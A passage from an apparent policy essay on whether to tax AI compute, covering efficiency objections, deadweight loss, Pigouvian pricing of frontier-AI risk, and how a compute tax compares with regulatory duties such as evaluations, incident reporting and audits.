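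Albrecht opposes a compute tax more broadly. He relies on a result by the economists Diamond and Mirrlees that governments should avoid taxing the inputs businesses use and instead redistribute from what businesses produce. He adds that investors can put their money elsewhere, so part of a tax on capital reduces workers' wages. Compute may also benefit people who don't pay for it, for example when one company's work on chips makes them cheaper for everybody. A subsidy could then make more sense than a tax.

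He also points out that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. A low tax deters only purchases that were barely worth making, while a high one also deters valuable ones. On the assumptions above, the loss from a $5,000 tax would be roughly 0.1% of spending on compute. A $25,000 tax would cause about 25 times that loss but raise less than five times as much money. Albrecht's objection is therefore much stronger at rates that might slow training than at low rates that would hardly slow anybody down.

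Korinek and Lockwood's preference has an exception for chip makers. If Nvidia earns far more than it needs to keep making chips, it would still make them if the excess were taxed. Taxing the excess is therefore an efficient way to raise money, but that part of the tax wouldn't slow training.

### The case for pricing harm

The rule against taxing business inputs is meant to raise revenue with as little damage as possible, so it doesn't rule out a tax on an activity that harms other people. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. A charge on pollution is one example, and the ideal rate equals the harm. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) include systemic risks from rapid frontier development among the harms that AI companies can impose on others. Albrecht accepts the principle but distrusts claims about external harms and benefits, because people can assert almost anything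 about them.

Others want to slow AI to protect jobs. The economist Simon Johnson has called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", according to the Cato Institute (2026). Albrecht concedes that a tax would slow automation and makes sense for anyone who simply wants less AI. Korinek and Lockwood also accept that when redistribution is costly, taxing compute could encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers instead of replacing them.

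Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025) favours energy, chips or compute time as practical things to tax because they are tangible. They are easier to measure than harm, but two identical chips can do work that carries very different risks.

Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, or about $14.40 per chip-hour. A tax equal to that harm would be about $630,000 per chip. Now suppose that such runs use 1% of all chip time and the other 99% is harmless. A uniform tax set at the average harm would be 14 cents per chip-hour, or about $6,300 per chip. Developers of the dangerous runs would pay about a hundredth of the expected harm, and harmless users such as weather forecasters would pay the same hourly rate.

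The size of the harm may also change over time. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) uses an economic model to show that a fixed AI tax causes large losses if policymakers guess wrongly about whether AI will replace workers or help them. It proposes taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise. A tax collected when a chip is sold fits that proposal badly, because the rate can't change after the sale and the chip may run for another five years. A yearly charge on chips or a tax on tokens would be easier to adjust.

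### A price compared with a duty

Two developers that each train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would each bear about $9.5 million of tax, even if one tests its model carefully and the other doesn't. The tax therefore gives neither of them a reason to fix a dangerous model.

A threshold can impose duties tied to a particular model. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce any risks found, and report serious incidents. The state laws also require incident reports, and Illinois requires yearly audits of large developers. In the illustration above, a test that led a developer to halve the chance of disaster would be worth $500 million, far more than the tax on the run.

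These duties have limits too, because a developer can publish a framework and still judge the risks badly. None of the three state laws requires a developer to get permission before training, and complying costs little compared with a frontier run, so the duties would barely slow training. A permit rule could stop a particular run if officials knew about it and recognised the danger. No tax rate can guarantee that, because a rich enough company or government can pay it.

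The tax does cover some computing that a threshold misses. It applies to the computing used to answer questions as well as to training, so a developer gains no tax advantage by training less and letting the model reason for longer. It also covers chips used for models just below a threshold. A developer that hides a training run from the regulator still pays the tax, as long as the chips it used were taxed. Some of the revenue could pay for the experts a regulator needs to check developers' tests. A thousandth of the $83 billion in the earlier example would be $83 million a year.
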